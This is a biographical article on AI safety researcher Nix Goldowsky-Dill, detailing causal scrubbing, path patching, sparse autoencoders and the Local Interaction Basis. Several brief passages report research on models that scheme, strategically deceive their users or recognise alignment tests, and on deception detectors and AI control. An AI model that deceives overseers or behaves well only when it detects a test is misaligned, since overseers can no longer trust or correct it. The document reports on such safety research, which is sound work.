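# Nicholas (Nix) Goldowsky-Dill: career and research at Redwood Research and Apollo Research

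## Career and current role: what the public record shows

Nicholas (Nix) Goldowsky-Dill is an AI safety researcher. They worked at Redwood Research on ways to test explanations of neural networks. They then moved to Apollo Research in London, first to its interpretability team and later to the team that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They are first author of a 2023 paper on path patching, a technique for tracing behaviour through a network, and of a 2025 paper on detecting deception from a model's internal state. The most recent dated document that lists their job is an Apollo advertisement from autumn 2025.

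### Background

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The parameters are numbers that stay fixed after training, and the activations are the values that parts of the network produce while processing a particular input. Training sets the parameters automatically, so no engineer writes down what any of them is for, and a large language model's file contains billions of unlabelled numbers.

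Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes the traditional procedure as breaking the network into components, then working out what each one does. For the first step, researchers often look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable in the input. Finding a feature does not explain how the parameters produce it, which is partly why Apollo's interpretability team was working on a new method.

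Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Apollo Research has also used the older term "deceptive alignment" for a model that appears to share its developers' aims but does not, and that can evade human oversight. Such a model is hard to test because it might behave well whenever it recognises a test. While recruiting in 2023, Apollo argued that examining a model's internals alongside its behaviour gives stronger assurance than behavioural tests alone. These "white-box" methods connect Goldowsky-Dill's interpretability research at Apollo with the evaluation work that came after it.

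Redwood Research is a nonprofit AI safety organisation in Berkeley, California. Around 2022 it put much of its effort into interpretability, and it later became better known for AI control, the design of safeguards meant to work even if a model is scheming. Shlegeris and Greenblatt, two of Goldowsky-Dill's co-authors from that period, discuss the organisation's history at length in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

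Apollo, the younger organization, reached its first anniversary on 29 May 2024, according to Apollo Research (2024) in *The First Year of Apollo Research*. It began under the fiscal sponsorship of another nonprofit, Rethink Priorities, with an interpretability team, a small governance group, and a team for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One of its first public results, prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit, demonstrated that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive the people it is working for. Apollo later tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and has since run similar tests with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its legal form, and setting up a product team to build tools for monitoring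 AI agents.

### From Redwood Research to Apollo

No first-hand public source gives Goldowsky-Dill's education, earlier work or route into AI safety. The earliest dated trace of their research is four posts published on the discussion site LessWrong on 3 December 2022, about causal scrubbing, a method for checking explanations of a neural network. All four appear on Goldowsky-Dill's profile page there, and the main post has "Redwood Research" in its title. The main post and the appendix each have eight authors, the two results posts each have nine, and Goldowsky-Dill is listed third on all four.

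The public record also includes a few undated comments by Goldowsky-Dill on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people try to estimate how much good different uses of money and time do. In one, Goldowsky-Dill examined someone else's model of the cost-effectiveness of undercover investigations. They found that one input, the average number of years for which an investigation has an effect, accounted for about 75% of the variance in the final estimate, and they asked that such reports briefly show the inputs that matter most. They also thought the model's range for this input was too optimistic compared with the figures other people used. Using one of those alternatives, 1.6 to 13 years, gave an estimate of 16 years of life affected per dollar, with a range from 4.2 to 43.

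In another comment, Goldowsky-Dill proposed a crude model for someone weighing direct research on AI safety against a "meta" role, meaning work that brings other people into the field. The model used how quickly the value of an additional researcher falls the later that researcher starts, and how many researchers a year the meta role would add who would not otherwise have come. The meta role seemed better with numbers plugged in, but Goldowsky-Dill said this did not match their overall gut feeling and stressed that recruits might take years to begin useful work. The comments show an interest in cost-effectiveness estimates and in how people choose safety careers, though Goldowsky-Dill does not explain in them how they chose their own.

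The next dated work is *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, written with Chris MacLeod, Lucas Sato and Aryaman Arora and dated April 2023. It is the oldest item on Goldowsky-Dill's author page in dblp, a computer science bibliography. The bibliography does not list employers, but the paper predates Apollo, according to the founding date Apollo gives.

Goldowsky-Dill moved to Apollo between late May 2023 and mid-May 2024, and no first-hand source gives a more exact date. The later limit comes from a post on 17 May 2024, in which Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors described a new way of training sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of features. A second post, on a method named the Local Interaction Basis, followed on 20 May. Goldowsky-Dill was also one of the eleven signatories of Apollo's one-year update on 29 May.

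Goldowsky-Dill seems to have joined Apollo in late 2023 or the first weeks of 2024, though this is a guess based on their absence from two job advertisements. In a 2023 hiring post, Apollo sought people to start between September and November and planned one to three offers for interpretability. It named Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun as the people doing that work, with guidance from Lee Sharkey, the chief strategy officer. In an undated advertisement on a job board, Apollo said that a hiring round had recently ended, but the interpretability team was still Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who hoped to add at least two people. Apollo then grew from 7 to 15 full-time staff in the roughly eight months before its first birthday, and Goldowsky-Dill was probably one of the new hires. They co-authored all three papers that the interpretability team counted as its output for the year, and were third of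 ten authors on the Local Interaction Basis paper, which would be a lot for someone who had only arrived in spring 2024.

In July 2024 Goldowsky-Dill was one of five authors of a list of more than 45 project ideas, published under the name of Apollo's interpretability team. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., January 2025), a review of the field by researchers from many institutions, lists Goldowsky-Dill's affiliation as Apollo.

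### From interpretability to evaluations

At the end of 2024 Apollo still planned to expand its interpretability work, and the team had three projects. The first was a new method that split a network's parameters, instead of its activations, into simple subnetworks. It had produced encouraging results, but only in toy models built to test the idea. The second tried white-box techniques for detecting deception and led to a paper in February 2025, with Goldowsky-Dill as first author. The third was a proposal, commissioned by a large philanthropic donor, for a programme to support the whole field. Apollo's leaders wrote that interpretability needed a strong research group outside the big AI companies, and that they would like Apollo to be that group. They were looking for a large funder to make it possible.

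Apollo Research's job advertisement *Evals Member Of The Technical Staff*, which had a deadline of 12 January 2025, also shows that the interpretability team was separate from the evaluations team. Apollo named six people on the evaluations team, not including Goldowsky-Dill, and told applicants they would sometimes work with the interpretability team, for example on white-box evaluations.

Apollo's next advertisement of this kind, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, with a deadline of 31 October 2025, lists eleven people on the evaluations team, including "Nix Goldowsky-Dill". It notes that Apollo was not hiring for interpretability roles. The job description says new staff can expect to deal with the governance team, and it no longer mentions the interpretability team. It also no longer describes Apollo's approach as combining interpretability with behavioural tests, and instead describes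 Apollo's work as detecting scheming, studying why it arises, and finding ways to reduce it.

Goldowsky-Dill therefore changed teams between the two notices, and their publications suggest that the move was gradual. By November 2024 Goldowsky-Dill had contributed to a paper on how developers might argue that a model is safe from scheming, along with members of both Apollo teams and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the causal scrubbing posts. In March 2025 they were the first-named author of a post about whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognises alignment tests. The other three authors were Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer of the evaluations team and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, who managed that team. A paper on training models not to scheme followed in September 2025, and its 19 authors include all eleven people on the autumn list. By then Goldowsky-Dill was plainly working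 with the evaluations team, whatever their formal title.

The title on Goldowsky-Dill's forum profiles was out of date. In April 2025 their profile on the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical work, listed them as "Interpretability Researcher at Apollo Research", and a copy of their LessWrong profile from June 2026 has the same words. The two sites share accounts, so both profiles show the same text, which nobody had edited for more than a year. It is no reason to doubt the job advertisement.

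In these documents, Apollo gives no reason for the shift. Money may have played a part. The plan for a larger interpretability group depended on a big funder, and the leadership complained in the same update that fundraising was taking time from its technical work. Apollo's evaluations team had also just found that several leading models were capable of scheming in a test setting, and concluded that developers could no longer defend those models by saying they were unable to scheme. It planned to measure how much harm a scheming model could do, and then to work on methods of control. The early results on deception detection were more modest. Apollo judged that such detectors could serve as one layer of defence but were not reliable enough on their own. An organisation short of money could reasonably have put evaluations first on that evidence, but whether Apollo reasoned this way is a guess.

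The change lasted. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) covers scheming research, monitoring and governance, and contains nothing about an interpretability team. Even evaluations had dropped to second priority by then, behind what Apollo calls the science of scheming, which is research into whether future models will develop unwanted preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail.

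### Last documented role

It is unclear whether Goldowsky-Dill is still at Apollo. A January 2026 copy of Apollo Research's *Team* page, which has more than twenty entries, does not list Goldowsky-Dill. It does list nine of the other ten people on the evaluations team in the autumn advertisement, all but Balesni. The omission is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that Goldowsky-Dill had left than it would be if the page showed only senior staff, but it is not proof. Staff pages contain mistakes and gaps (one entry on this one is a job title with no name), and some people prefer not to appear on them.

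A later copy of Apollo Research's *About Apollo* page, from 2026, also doesn't show Goldowsky-Dill's name. This adds very little, because the page shows only eight people above a button for viewing the rest, and several researchers from the January list don't appear either.

Goldowsky-Dill's online profiles, however, still listed Apollo in 2026. In January, the Effective Altruism Forum page gave "Technical AI Safety Researcher @ Apollo Research" and a London location, and in June the LessWrong profile named Apollo as the employer. People often forget to update such pages after changing jobs, and the LessWrong job title was already out of date while Goldowsky-Dill was certainly at Apollo, so neither profile is conclusive. Publications don't settle the question either, because the newest paper on the dblp page, as of 8 December 2025, was the September paper on training models not to scheme.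 There is no newer affiliation on public record, and the last role with a firm date is membership of Apollo's evaluations team in autumn 2025.

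## Redwood Research: testing explanations of neural networks

By 2022 researchers had published several explanations of how language models carry out small tasks, but they had no agreed way to measure how good an explanation was. *Causal Scrubbing*, the main post of Redwood Research's four from December 2022, gives two examples of how teams checked their own work. One team, which thought it had found where a model stores facts, altered the neurons there and tested whether the model then behaved as though it believed the altered fact. Another offered six separate lines of evidence for its account of how models learn from the text in their prompts. Evaluating such results took close knowledge of both the model and the explanation, and a good deal of personal judgement. Redwood wanted a test that researchers could apply mechanically to almost any explanation.

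Many existing checks relied on ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers usually set the part's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs. Redwood objected that the network might never produce such a value in normal use, so the later layers could respond unpredictably. The team preferred resampling ablation, which replaces the activation with the one the network produces on another, randomly chosen input. This value does occur in normal use, but it carries no information about the original input.

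Setting a module's output to zero and resampling it can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the module matters. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network that normally relies on two modules but has learned to use a third whenever the second outputs zero. Setting the second module to zero triggers this fallback, so performance barely changes and the module appears useless. Resampling makes the module pass on wrong information instead, and performance drops.

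### How causal scrubbing works

Researchers first write their explanation as a formal hypothesis with three parts. They draw a graph of the network, with calculations as nodes and arrows showing which results feed into which. They draw a smaller graph, called the interpretation, of what they think the network is computing. Then they link each node of the interpretation to a node of the network. Any part of the network without a counterpart in the interpretation counts as unimportant for the behaviour being explained.

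Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and predicts whether a label is true or false. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D checks whether at least one of those conditions holds. Part C and the third number don't matter. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have a first number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other without harming the network's performance, and C's activation can come from any input.

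Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset. Its correct answer will serve to score the network at the end.
2. Start at the output and look at each part that feeds into it. If the part is important, pick a new input at random from those that match the reference input on whatever this part is supposed to represent.
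3. Do the same for everything that feeds into that part, with the new input as the reference, and carry on back to the start of the network.
4. If a part is unimportant, take its activation from any random input. Unimportant parts that feed into the same node share one.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, record the loss, and repeat many times to get an average.

The loss measures how bad the network's predictions are. A part that feeds into two others may need a different activation for each, so the algorithm follows every route from input to output separately.

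If the hypothesis is right, scrubbing should barely change the loss. The authors put the result on a scale where 100% is the loss of the untouched model and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers at random:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (random loss − model loss) × 100%

Suppose, for illustration, that the model has a loss of 0.2, the random baseline is 1.0, and the loss after scrubbing is 0.4. The hypothesis then recovers 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 75%. The score can go above 100% or below zero, and the authors warn that it means little as a fraction. It is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

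The method lets researchers split or merge the network's parts as they like, provided that the redrawn version gives the same output on every input. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, called this freedom "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". In the extreme case, someone could redraw the whole network as a lookup table of answers, which would explain nothing. The published appendix accepts this, on the grounds that causal scrubbing is only meant to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

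Goldowsky-Dill's co-authors on the main post are Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Ryan Greenblatt, Jenny Nitishinskaya, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Buck Shlegeris and Nate Thomas. The post lists its authors alphabetically, so Goldowsky-Dill's third place doesn't indicate how much they contributed. LessWrong's *Causal scrubbing* page lists Tao Lin as a ninth author of both results posts. The acknowledgements credit Lin with writing the software and Kshitij Sachan with contributing to early versions of the method, but don't attribute any specific part of the work to Goldowsky-Dill.

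### The parenthesis classifier

The team's first test case was a tiny network that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. It is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, with three layers of two attention heads each. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. Researchers number heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer.

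Redwood had already worked out by hand how this network seemed to operate. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has as many opening as closing parentheses. Head 2.1 checks that, reading from the right, no opening parenthesis turns up without a closing one to match it. The team then tested this account in increasing detail:

| Version of the hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, head 2.1 checks the nesting | 88% |
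| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis | 93% |
| Adds where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 88% |
| Adds, instead, that head 2.1 checks each position separately | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate account of how an earlier head counts parentheses | 84% |
| Combines the detailed accounts of all three heads | 72% |

Scores tend to fall as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps and each swap can expose a mistake. The combined version mixes activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but wrong or incomplete in several small ways.

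The 72% is less impressive than it looks. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, while a classifier that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true rate in the data, would have had a loss of 0.573. One author conceded in a comment that they should have included this comparison. The score looks high because the random baseline's loss is so high, at 4.30. The network is very confident, and confident predictions produce large losses when the answers are shuffled. The author still thought the explanation was meaningful, since the scrubbed network's output retained useful information about the right answer. It was correct 82% of the time, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

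The classifier experiments also showed that a score can rise for the wrong reason. Starting from the version that scored 77%, the team split the information reaching head 2.1 into separate pieces and drew each piece from a different input. That allowed more swaps, so the score should have dropped, but two variants scored 81% and 84%. In the original version, a misleading signal at one position often made the head treat the whole string as unbalanced. Mixing the pieces diluted those signals, and the team decided the improvement was not legitimate.

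Causal scrubbing can therefore fail to reject a false hypothesis, as the Redwood team acknowledged when it introduced the method. It also can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and it can overrate an explanation that leaves out parts of the network that suppress a behaviour. Redwood responded that a better argument could always overturn an explanation of a network. The team proposed adding an adversary, who would try to make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changed the score most. An explanation should survive this unless it had left out something important.

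### Induction heads

The other test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If "Nathan" is split into the tokens "N" and "athan" and has already appeared in the text, an induction head lets the model predict "athan" the next time "N" appears.

According to the standard account, from researchers at Anthropic, this takes two heads. A "previous-token head" in an early layer marks each token with the one before it, so "athan" carries a mark for "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer finds a token with that mark, "athan", and copies it into the prediction. It finds the token by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The information it copies is called the value.

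Redwood tested this on a language model with only two layers, at tokens where induction tends to help. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the team used a different zero point from the one in the formula above. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the share of that 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. The team tested the query, key and value separately and then all at once:

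| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as if they looked only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
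| Adds some exceptions to the behaviour of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The team did not favour the version with the highest score, 91%, because it leaves four heads alone without explaining what they do. The next version makes a definite claim about three of them and scores only five points lower. Overall, induction in this model uses more information than the standard account allows, including a match on several tokens instead of one. The 35% score did not greatly surprise people in the field, however. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original work and asked them to guess the score, their guesses were roughly right.

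### Path patching

Among Redwood's work, Goldowsky-Dill has the clearest individual credit for *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, as its first author. Path patching is narrower in scope than causal scrubbing because it identifies which routes through a network matter for a behaviour, but not what the network computes along them.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022, in a study of how the language model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They changed what one attention head sent to the query, key or value of one or more later heads, and measured the effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths from input to output, in any network that can be drawn as a graph.

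A small network shows how this differs from patching a whole component. Suppose it has two layers, f and g, and each layer adds its result to what it received. The output for an input x is

g(f(x) + x) + f(x) + x

The input appears four times because there are four routes to the output: through both layers, through g alone, through f alone, and through neither. Replacing f's activation everywhere would change two of these routes at once. Path patching can feed a different input, x′, into just one of them, such as the route through both layers:

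g(f(x′) + x) + f(x) + x

If the output stays the same, g doesn't depend on the information from f, even though f may still matter through its direct route.

To test a hypothesis, researchers feed the original input into the routes they think are important and a second input into all the others. The average change in the output is the "average unexplained effect". They compare it with the change that results when no route counts as important:

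proportion explained = (1 − average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect) × 100%

The paper describes path patching as a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. Path patching needs only two inputs per run, so it takes less compute. The induction experiments of December 2022 had already used much the same method, with one substitute text for each original.

The new paper also addressed a weakness in the earlier scores. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs for which they knew the right explanation. The method could identify true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but they also reported limitations. One problem is that causal scrubbing compares average losses, so if a bad hypothesis raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others, the errors can cancel out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues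 prevented this in their induction experiments by taking the absolute difference at each token before averaging. Scheurer later worked with Goldowsky-Dill at Apollo.

The standard account of induction explained only 28.2% of the effect in a two-layer model when tested on this stricter measure and over all tokens instead of a favourable selection. Adding routes through other first-layer heads at the same position raised the share to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

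The researchers then examined the words the hypothesis got wrong. Many were names that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport" in a profile of the musician Jon Batiste. They proposed that one of the two induction heads, 1.5, was also "parroting", which means making a word that has already appeared more likely to be predicted again, whatever came before it. The hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps but only about 46% where any kind of repetition helps, which fits this idea. Adding the routes needed for parroting raised the overall score to 73.5%. An "induction head" can therefore have more than one function, though about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained.

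The other experiments used GPT-2 and prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with numbers from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, and the team wanted to know which attention heads carry information about N. Replacing N with a different number identified fewer heads than the older technique of adding random noise to the input.

Heads 5.6 and 6.1 in the smallest GPT-2 show why. The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 cut this to 82.5%, and adding noise to the input of head 6.1 cut it to 83.9%, but giving either head a different number had almost no effect. The researchers suggested that these heads help the model detect that a number is present but don't convey which number it is. Two of the model's 144 heads recovered 72.8% of the effect, and eight recovered 98.0%.

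A high score shows that a set of routes is enough to reproduce a behaviour, but not that it includes every route involved. The paper gives the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical parts. Any majority of them would get a perfect score, and the rest would look irrelevant. An explanation that scores well on one set of prompts may also fail on other text. The largest model the team tested had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2023.

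### Overlap with causal abstraction

Other researchers tested explanations by swapping activations between inputs before Redwood did. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues used an early form of "causal abstraction" analysis in 2020 to study how language models handle word meaning and negation, and developed the theory further in 2021 and 2022. Causal abstraction tests whether a simple model of cause and effect is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Its basic tool, the interchange intervention, sets part of a network to the value it would have on another input, which is the same operation as resampling ablation.

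A reader pointed out the similarity soon after the causal scrubbing posts appeared. Someone, presumably one of the authors, replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm" for a related problem. Another commenter disagreed, listing the differences and calling them variations on the same basic idea.

That exchange led Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev to write the longer *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023). Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote the causal scrubbing posts. Geiger's method makes the same swap in the network and in the simplified model, including swaps that should change the answer, then checks whether their outputs agree. Causal scrubbing changes only the network, and only in ways that should not change the answer. But it follows each route separately, so it can combine more inputs in one run.

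Jenner and colleagues found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. For instance, causal scrubbing always accepts the uninformative explanation that every part of the network matters and passes on everything it receives, because that explanation allows no swaps. Redwood experimented with penalising larger explanations to address this problem.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) fit both Redwood methods into the older theory in *Causal Abstraction*, a *Journal of Machine Learning Research* paper that aims to describe many interpretability techniques in one mathematical language. They treat path patching as a series of interchange interventions in which the result of one swap can feed into the next, and they group causal scrubbing with ablation methods. Aryaman Arora, the fourth author of the path patching paper, also co-authored *Causal Abstraction*. Their account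 makes the Redwood methods look less like a separate invention, but it doesn't weaken the experimental results.

### What Redwood made of the results

The scores were hard to interpret. A few months after the causal scrubbing posts, one author wrote that their biggest regret was having thought they knew what the numbers meant. A score of 95% would have justified calling an explanation basically correct. The actual scores were lower, and the author could not tell whether the explanations were good enough to be useful for AI safety or too incomplete to be of any use.

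A later comment, apparently by Shlegeris (a reply calls the writer Buck), was much harsher about the whole field. The commenter described the project's main contribution as negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon that line of work within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples, and thought researchers should judge their methods by their performance on practical tasks. He still called causal scrubbing a solid intellectual contribution, but said few people had built on it, partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked reasonably well on very small models, including one trained to do modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up.

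## Apollo's interpretability team: finding the features a network uses

Redwood's methods tested explanations that someone had already written in terms of a network's parts. In a language model, neurons and attention heads make poor units for such explanations. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated kinds of text, and an attention head can do more than one job, like the induction head that also "parroted" earlier words. When Goldowsky-Dill joined Apollo, its interpretability team was looking for better units.

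A layer's activations form a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. There is evidence that many features correspond to directions in this space, each a mixture of neurons. A network might have more features than dimensions, which is known as superposition. This can work because only a few features are active at a time. Or it might have no more features than dimensions, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. In May 2024 the team published one method for each possibility.

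### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are built for superposition. An SAE turns a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of feature activations, Enc(a), most of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild a by adding up the matching directions from its dictionary. Standard training minimises

L_local = ‖a − SAE(a)‖² + φ‖Enc(a)‖₁

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second adds up the feature activations, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and φ sets the weight of this second term.

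Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, objected to the first term, which penalises an error according to its size even if later layers do not use the part of the activation that is wrong. An SAE can therefore fill its dictionary with patterns in the text that hardly affect the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries also tend to split a feature into more specific versions, and in the extreme case every piece of data could have its own entry.

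Their alternative puts the SAE's output back into the model in place of the original activations, runs the remaining layers, and compares the final predictions:

L_e2e = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖Enc(a)‖₁

Here y is the model's original set of probabilities for the next token, ŷ is the set it produces with the SAE inserted, and the KL divergence measures how much the two sets differ. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

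This leaves a loophole, because the SAE could produce the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the model doesn't normally use. A second version closes it, at least partly, by also penalising changes to the activations in those layers:

L_e2e+downstream = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖Enc(a)‖₁ + β/(L − l) × Σ‖â(k) − a(k)‖²

The SAE sits at layer l of L, the sum runs over the layers k between it and the output, and β sets the weight of the new term.

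The main experiments used GPT-2 small, with 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens for training and dictionaries that began with 46,080 entries. Inserting any SAE makes the model's predictions somewhat worse, so the team picked three SAEs at layer 6 that did roughly the same damage:

| Training | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
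| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
| End-to-end + downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The original model had a loss of 3.139. With the same number of active features, each new version raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. The new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the standard SAE still performed worse when the team doubled its training data or gave it a larger dictionary. Results were similar at two other layers and on a much smaller model trained on children's stories.

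Training the plain end-to-end version twice from different random starting points gave quite different features, so many sets of features can apparently produce the same predictions. This version also greatly changed the activations in later layers. These flaws matter more than the savings in the table if the goal is to find the features the model itself uses. The downstream version largely fixed both, and its features were about as consistent between runs as those of a standard SAE.

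A further concern is that the new SAEs were trained on something very close to the measure used to judge them. Braun and colleagues replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to train for that directly. As a separate check, they had one language model describe each feature from examples and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The downstream and standard SAEs scored about the same when they had similar numbers of active features. When they increased loss by similar amounts, the downstream SAEs scored higher at layers 2 and 6 but not at layer 10.

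According to the contribution statement, Sharkey had the idea and did most of the experimental design, and Braun led the analysis and software. Goldowsky-Dill contributed to the analysis and software and led two of the detailed analyses.

One of these looked at why the end-to-end SAEs rebuilt activations so badly, and found that scale was part of the reason. At layer 6, excluding the first token of each text, the plain end-to-end SAE's output was on average only 31% as long as the original activation, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, so shrinking them does little harm to its predictions.

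The other concerned a cluster of features at layer 10, of which 593 came from the standard SAE and only two from the downstream version. The features had no obvious shared meaning, but they all pointed away from one particular direction, along which the first token of a text has an unusually large activation. Goldowsky-Dill tested this direction with resampling ablation, the technique Redwood had favoured. Ablating it everywhere except at the first token changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any of the other leading directions they tried. The standard SAE had therefore preserved a quantity that the model barely used, which is the kind of waste the new training method was meant to avoid, although this example covers only one direction in one layer.

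### The Local Interaction Basis

Work on the team's other method had begun earlier. In its August 2023 hiring post, Apollo Research described a new approach to interpretability that it was keeping private "due to potential infohazard concerns", meaning that publishing it might do harm. This was probably an early form of the Local Interaction Basis (LIB), whose theory Lucius Bushnaq had started developing before anyone else joined the project.

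Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, assumed that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Finding the features is then a matter of choosing the right axes. A common choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the axes along which the activations vary most, but a direction can vary a lot without affecting anything later in the network. LIB starts with PCA and then chooses new axes by their effect on the next layer:

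f̂ = Λ^½ V D^−½ U H f

From right to left, H subtracts the average activation from f, U rotates the result onto the PCA axes, and D^−½ drops axes with almost no variance and rescales the rest to have equal variance. V then rotates the axes towards the directions that most affect the next layer, and Λ^½ scales each axis in proportion to its effect, which removes any axis with no effect. The team found V and Λ by applying singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to the gradients of the next layer's features. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards.

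The researchers then graphed how strongly features in neighbouring layers affect each other, and deleted the weakest connections until performance began to drop. They hoped LIB would need fewer connections than PCA, since a sparser graph should be easier to understand.

LIB did fairly well on small networks. Five models trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 had about 14 irrelevant PCA features between them in the middle layer, but only three irrelevant LIB features. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five models, but across the next layer in only three. Its features were no more likely than PCA's to represent a single thing.

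Goldowsky-Dill led the analysis of the second test, on five simple networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks were only 47–48% accurate, but LIB beat PCA at every layer in all five. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy. LIB also found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles nearly as well as the whole network did, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along LIB's direction, so the direction might also have had some other function. To test this, the team set each image's activation along it to the average for the image's true category, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was unsurprising because the team had supplied part of the answer, but the network clearly used this direction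 to tell animals from vehicles.

The results on language models were disappointing. In GPT-2 small, the team could delete 80–95% of the connections with either method before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB was only slightly better. Most of LIB's features made little sense. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but that didn't explain why it responded moderately to other texts. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB in its current form did not work for language models, and suspected that its assumption about the number of features was wrong. They also found SAE features subjectively easier to interpret. The failure is only mild evidence for superposition, because a poor choice of axes could also explain it.

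Goldowsky-Dill did much of the practical work on LIB. They worked with Braun to adapt the software to large language models and with Stefan Heimersheim to run the main experiments. Goldowsky-Dill and Heimersheim shared the language-model analysis equally. Goldowsky-Dill also wrote the code for the connection-deleting tests.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) set out the theory behind LIB in a separate paper, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, which they call degeneracy. It can arise when activations in a layer are redundant, when the gradients passed back to a layer are redundant, or when several neurons switch on for exactly the same inputs. They argued that a description of the network that ignores these differences should be easier to interpret, and LIB was an attempt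 to remove the first two kinds of degeneracy. Goldowsky-Dill played a small part, helping to run experiments on early versions of the method and giving feedback on the writing.

### Position and meaning

The few LIB features that made sense in GPT-2 small mostly tracked a token's position in the text. Position explained about 97% of the variation in the first four features. Goldowsky-Dill drafted that part of the paper and soon afterwards raised a related concern about someone else's work.

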